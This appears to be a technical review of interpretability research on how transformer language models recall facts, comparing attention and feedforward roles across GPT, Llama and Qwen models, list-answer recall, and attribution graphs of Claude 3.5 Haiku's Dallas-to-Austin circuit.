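Attention and feedforward layers can both select the answer, so only experiments on trained language models can show which of them does. Each of the two 2026 papers limits which component can select it in its small trained models, by restricting attention to one head or by leaving out the feedforward layer. Language models have many attention and feedforward layers, and they learn from text in which facts are correlated and some are far more common than others.

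A possible test is to change the relation in a prompt while holding every head's attention to the subject at its old values. If attention selects which attribute to extract, the model should still tend to give the old relation's answer. If a feedforward gate or the relation's own contribution selects it, the model should switch to the new relation's answer. The result may differ between models, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall depends mainly on early feedforward layers in most GPT models but on early attention layers in most Qwen models.

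## Tests on newer models and on questions with several answers

The evidence for early feedforward enrichment comes mostly from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, and newer models may work differently. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They tested five models from the GPT family, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, so they don't add a new design.

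### Restoring and zeroing outputs in 17 models

Choe and colleagues examined the last subject position in 100 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model completes correctly. In their first experiment, they added noise to the subject and then restored attention or feedforward outputs at that position. Early feedforward outputs had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models, as the three-step account predicts. In the Qwen models, early attention outputs also had large effects.

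They then set the attention or feedforward outputs at this position to zero in five consecutive layers, much as Geva and colleagues had done with ten. They measured the effect with a looser version of the attributes rate. One of the model's top 50 tokens counts if a separate model gives it a high enough score for similarity in meaning to any word in the subject's word set. At their threshold of 0.7, "laptop" matches "computer" (0.71), but "cinema" does not match "movie" (0.68).

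In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing early feedforward outputs lowered the rate sharply. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, zeroing early attention outputs also caused a sharp drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention layers.

A five-layer window covers 31 percent of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B, 18 percent in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 10 percent in GPT-2 XL, so the test is harsher for models with fewer layers. This can't explain the result for Qwen, because the test was harshest for Llama 3.2 1B, which still fitted the feedforward pattern. But it could make early attention look less important in GPT-2 XL than it is, since more layers remain to make up for the loss.

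The pattern also has exceptions within each family:

- In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention outputs had a clear effect, unlike in the other GPT models.
- In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring attention outputs had no clear effect, yet zeroing them in the early layers lowered the rate markedly.
- The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results, while the 14-billion-parameter one depended on both early attention and early feedforward layers.

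The DeepSeek model based on Llama 3.1 8B followed the feedforward pattern, so DeepSeek's additional training doesn't seem to have changed where recall takes place. Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that would explain the difference between families but found none. Llama and Qwen models both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The number of heads doesn't explain the difference either, because Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 336 heads, and Qwen2.5 14B, with 1,920, both rely on early attention, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, doesn't. Feedforward layer size and vocabulary size didn't separate the families either.

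### The conflict between restoring and severing

A third experiment points the other way. Choe and colleagues repeated the severing test, which restores a clean vector and then holds later attention or feedforward outputs at their corrupted values. To choose which layers to sever, they measured how unevenly the effects are spread over a model's $L$ layers, using the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |E_i - E_j|}{2L \sum_i E_i}$$

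Here $E_i$ is the normalized effect at layer $i$. The coefficient is 0 if all layers have the same effect and $1 - 1/L$ if a single layer has all of it. In the Qwen model, the attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer. Severing the layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the effect of restoration by these amounts:

| Model | Attention severed | Feedforward severed |
|---|---|---|
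| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek model based on Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing experiment more than the severing experiment. They argue that information can get around a severed attention layer by other routes, whereas a feedforward layer works on one token at a time and has no such routes around it. They therefore reject severing as a measure of how much a model stores in attention, which would rank GPT-2 XL highest and the two Qwen-based models lowest.

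More specifically, severing could miss the role of attention because the other subject tokens stay corrupted. Suppose that noise corrupts both "Beats" and "Music", and the researchers restore a clean vector at "Music" in layer 2. If a head in layer 4 then reads from "Beats", it gets a corrupted vector whether or not the researchers sever attention. Severing can remove little more than what "Music" reads from itself, along with any changes in where its heads attend. Restoring the attention output directly, by contrast, supplies clean information about "Beats" that the corrupted run lacks.

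Restoring early attention can therefore have a large effect even though severing it has a small one. Together, these results suggest that early attention in Qwen carries important information from the subject's other tokens, but they don't show whether that information is a fact about Beats Music or only the first half of the name.

### Storing facts or assembling the name

The same combination of results had already appeared in GPT-J. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts and found that the earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the last subject position, which they had not seen in GPT-2 XL. Severing the feedforward layers shifted the curve of effects across layers, but severing attention did not. They inferred that early attention combines the tokens of a name into one vector, and that the feedforward layers then retrieve stored information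 about that name.

This explanation would also fit Qwen. Severing the feedforward layers removes about 84 percent of the effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B, close to the figure for Llama 3.2 1B, so the restored vector must still pass through feedforward layers before the model can use it. If early attention assembles names, zeroing it should also do great damage. In Pythia, removing attention in either of the first two layers was catastrophic for recalling an athlete's sport, although feedforward layers did the lookup. Yona and colleagues found early feedforward neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that selectively affect recall about one person, which would be surprising if attention had already retrieved the facts.

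Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention matters only because it assembles names that span several tokens. They used 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens and so need no assembly. Restoring early attention still had a larger effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it than in GPT models. The researchers conclude that the reliance on early attention is a property of the model, not a side effect of long names.

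This result rules out the simplest version of the name-assembly explanation, but it doesn't show that attention stores the facts. A head can also attend to the position it writes to. If the subject is the first token in the prompt, the mask leaves it nothing else to read, so every head gives it a weight of 1. Leaving out normalization, the attention output is then

$$\mathbf{a}_1^{\ell} = \mathbf{x}_1^{\ell-1} \sum_h W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$$

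In the first layer, this is a fixed linear transformation of the token's embedding. The matrices may contain facts, as some of GPT-2 XL's heads seem to when they map "iPod" to "Apple". But the output may instead be a second copy of the token's identity, which the feedforward layers then use for the lookup. Restoring the output after adding noise would help the model in either case.

The evidence thus supports a difference in how much Qwen models depend on early attention, but not yet a difference in where they store facts. A modified severing test could help settle this by restoring only the early attention outputs in Qwen while holding all later feedforward outputs at the subject to their corrupted values. If the model still recovered the answer, attention would have supplied the attribute; otherwise, attention would have supplied only something the feedforward layers need for their lookup.

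Choe and colleagues also suggest that methods for editing facts should target attention in Qwen models, but they don't try this. Even a successful edit would be weak evidence about where the models store facts, as the edits of GPT-J showed.

In every model tested, the token just after the subject became more important when the subject was a single token. Choe and colleagues suggest that a one-token subject offers too few positions for knowledge to build up, so the model continues at the next token. If so, some enrichment happens after the subject, and experiments that measure only the last subject position will miss it when names are short.

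### Questions with several answers

Prompts like "Beats Music is owned by" have one correct answer, but many relations have several. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied prompts that ask for three answers, such as three cities in a country. The model has to recall correct answers and avoid repeating them.

A model could retrieve a different city at each step, using attention heads that first detect which cities are already in the list. It could also raise the scores of all the candidates at every step and then lower the scores of those already used. The causal mask restricts both strategies. In "List three cities from France: 1. Paris 2.", the vectors at "France" are the same as before the model wrote "Paris", so any difference between the first and second steps must come from the tokens after "France" or from how the last position uses information from earlier positions.

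Yan and Jia tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with three wordings of each question. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct:

| Question | Subjects | All correct, Llama | All correct, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.1% | 9.1% |

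The low scores for songs and films partly reflect strict marking. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counts as wrong if the reference list has only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Even so, the selection means the results describe successful recall about relatively well-known people.

They first projected each layer's attention and feedforward output at the last position onto the vocabulary. In the middle layers, attention strongly raised the score of the subject's name but barely raised the scores of the answers. From the middle layers onward, feedforward layers raised the scores of all three answers much more than attention did. From about layer 28, both lowered the scores of answers already given. In the final layers, both raised the answers' scores again, especially for answers not yet given.

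So the models follow the second strategy, which Yan and Jia call promote-then-suppress. The following invented scores illustrate the second step for France:

| | Paris | Lyon | Nice | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Suppression | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The model outputs "Lyon" although promotion alone would still score "Paris" higher. The answer again comes from adding up contributions, as it does when Pythia combines information from the subject and the relation.

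### Token Lens

The output of an attention layer mixes information from the whole prompt. To find out what the layer takes from particular tokens, Yan and Jia introduced Token Lens. For a set of positions $T$, such as the tokens of the subject's name, it adds up only what the layer's heads read from those positions:

$$\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell}[T] = \sum_h \sum_{c \in T} A_{Nc}^{\ell,h}\, \mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1} W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$$

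Projecting this vector onto the vocabulary shows which tokens the layer promotes or suppresses because of $T$. Chughtai and colleagues split scores by source token in the same way for single heads, whereas Token Lens sums the contributions of all heads in a layer.

Feedforward layers don't read other positions, so they need a different method. Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to $T$ in every layer and compared the feedforward outputs before and after. If $\mathbf{m}_N^{\ell}$ is the normal output and $\tilde{\mathbf{m}}_N^{\ell}$ the output after the block, the difference for token $w$ is roughly

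$$\Delta_w^{\ell} \approx \frac{1}{\rho}\,(\mathbf{m}_N^{\ell} - \tilde{\mathbf{m}}_N^{\ell})\cdot\mathbf{e}_w$$

where $\rho$ again stands for the final normalization. A positive value means that the layer uses information from $T$ to promote the token. Because the block covers all layers, this information may have passed through other feedforward layers first.

With these tools, Yan and Jia could separate the roles of different parts of the prompt:

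- Subject: In the middle layers, attention to "France" mainly promotes "France" itself. Feedforward layers use this information to promote the cities. In late layers, attention to the subject lowers the score of its name, which would be a wrong answer.
- Earlier answers: Late attention to "Paris" lowers the score of "Paris", and feedforward layers strengthen this effect. They also use "Paris" to promote new answers such as "Lyon", though less than they use the subject.
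- Last position: From about layer 28, attention from the last position to itself raises all three answers, and most of all the one that the model is about to give.

Causal tracing supports the view that both the subject and the earlier answers matter. When Yan and Jia added noise to either, restoring some of the model's original outputs raised the probability of the next answer by up to about 55 percentage points. Early feedforward layers mattered at the subject, as in GPT-2 XL, and also at the earlier answers. At the last position, middle attention layers and late feedforward layers mattered.

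When Yan and Jia stopped the last position from attending to itself, late feedforward layers compensated for the missing information by promoting the answers more than usual. This resembles the Hydra effect that McGrath and colleagues found in another model.

Yan and Jia also asked whether some heads specialize in promotion and others in suppression. They counted a head as promoting if it raised the subject or any of the three answers by at least one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing if it lowered any of them by as much. Heads that often did one also tended to do the other. Yan and Jia take this as a sign that recall and suppression may not be independent. But heads with larger outputs would cross both thresholds more often, so the correlation doesn't establish that promotion and suppression share a mechanism.

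The results held for longer lists where the researchers could check them. With five answers, only the questions about films had more than 100 correct lists from each model, and the patterns at the fourth and fifth answers matched the earlier ones. With ten answers, neither model produced 100 correct lists for any question.

### How far the lookup moves to the feedforward layers

On list questions, attention seems to bring mostly the subject's name, rather than the attribute, to the last position. Feedforward layers then promote the answers, as they promote "Warsaw" after "Poland" in GPT-2 Medium. Yan and Jia's results extend this finding to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and to relations that aren't one-to-one. Merullo and colleagues had found little trace of the subject's name for relations in which several subjects share an answer, whereas a question asking for a list of cities has one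 subject and several answers.

The shift is smaller for cities than for songs and films. For cities, attention to the country clearly promoted some of the answers, so it supplies part of the attribute, although the country's name still scored higher.

It's also unclear how much of the feedforward promotion is specific to the subject. Yan and Jia measured promotion for the three cities that the model names, but not for cities in other countries. If the feedforward layers raised "Berlin" as much as "Lyon", they would only be promoting cities in general, as the feedforward layers in Pythia promote countries. Blocking attention to "France" reduces the promotion of French cities, but it might reduce the promotion of German ones equally, because the model would lose the information that the question is about a country.

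General promotion is a less likely explanation for songs. The first token of "Shape of You" is an ordinary word, and a feedforward layer that promoted every word that can begin a song title would promote much of the vocabulary. Something specific to Ed Sheeran must raise "Shape", but it could still come from attention. Attention might supply a representation of the whole song, which vocabulary projection can't show as a single token, and the feedforward layers might only convert it into the first word of the title. This would also explain why attention seems to promote the answers least when they are titles.

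Yan and Jia acknowledge that they can't reliably distinguish a layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already present in the residual stream. Their results show that late feedforward layers at the last position play a large part in making answers the model's top predictions. It is still unknown whether these layers also store the link between France and Lyon.

### Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

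In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied a different method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The question involves two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the prompt doesn't mention Texas.

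The method replaces the model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce their outputs. Its units, called features, are active on few inputs and often respond to a recognizable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones:

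$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \mathbf{f}^{k} D^{k \to \ell}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}^{k}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and $D^{k \to \ell}$ contains the vectors that these features write into the output of layer $\ell$. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly $s$ affects $t$ through all the linear paths between them. The total input to a feature is the sum of the weights of the arrows into it.

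In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals, which the researchers label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. Dallas also promotes Austin directly, without going through Texas, but this effect is weaker.

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They pushed groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation:

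- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.
- Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

The "say a capital" features resemble the relation vectors in GPT-2 Medium. The California swap is consistent with the argument that such a vector can't choose the city, because the features that favor capitals stayed in place and the choice between Austin and Sacramento depended on the state features.

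The Dallas prompt also goes beyond the three-step account. The prompt has no "Texas" token, so early feedforward layers can't add the capital of Texas to the vector there. They might add Austin to the vector at "Dallas", which would give the direct route. On the route through Texas, the model has to infer the state and then retrieve its capital, so at least one lookup happens after the first has finished.

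### What frozen attention leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Ameisen and colleagues report that the replacement model built with their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts, after they had excluded the easiest ones. For each graph they add correction terms that make the output match exactly, but the replacement model may still use a different mechanism.

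Another limitation, which matters particularly for factual recall, is that the method holds attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The graph therefore shows what information the heads move but not why they attend where they do. If the word "capital" made heads attend more strongly to "Dallas", the graph would show a strong arrow from the Dallas features but no arrow from "capital" to explain its strength. Because the graph can show the relation adding its own contribution to the answer but not selecting an attribute by redirecting attention, finding an additive mechanism with this method is weak evidence against selection.

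Another example in the same study suggests that selection does occur. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small", features for antonyms become active at the last position in the middle layers. Replacing them with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym in English, French and Chinese, although the synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength. In the French version, the antonym features seem to affect the features for "large" mainly by changing where heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a counterexample that shows a weakness of their approach.

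The graphs also provide little evidence about where the model stores a fact. An arrow from Texas to "say Austin" combines paths through the residual stream with paths through attention heads, so the association could lie partly in a head's value-output matrix. Because a feature can write to many layers, the original model may look up the fact in a different layer from the one where the feature reads its input. Even the interventions are only partly independent of the graph. Up to a chosen layer, the researchers hold features at their altered values, which forces direct effects there to agree with the graph's predictions. They regard changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch to "Sacramento", as the best evidence.

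Later studies have examined the Dallas example in open models. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a very similar circuit that recalls the state and then its capital. In both that work and Anthropic's, people interpreted the graphs, so *ADAG* uses a set of questions about capitals to test a fully automatic procedure that groups the components of each graph and describes each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) built graphs for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million features, again with attention frozen.

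These replications make it less likely that the two-step circuit is specific to Claude, but they use the same kind of question, and capitals are among the easiest relations for every method. They also don't include the most capable models of 2026. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, as do the newest Llama and Qwen models in the comparison by Choe and colleagues.
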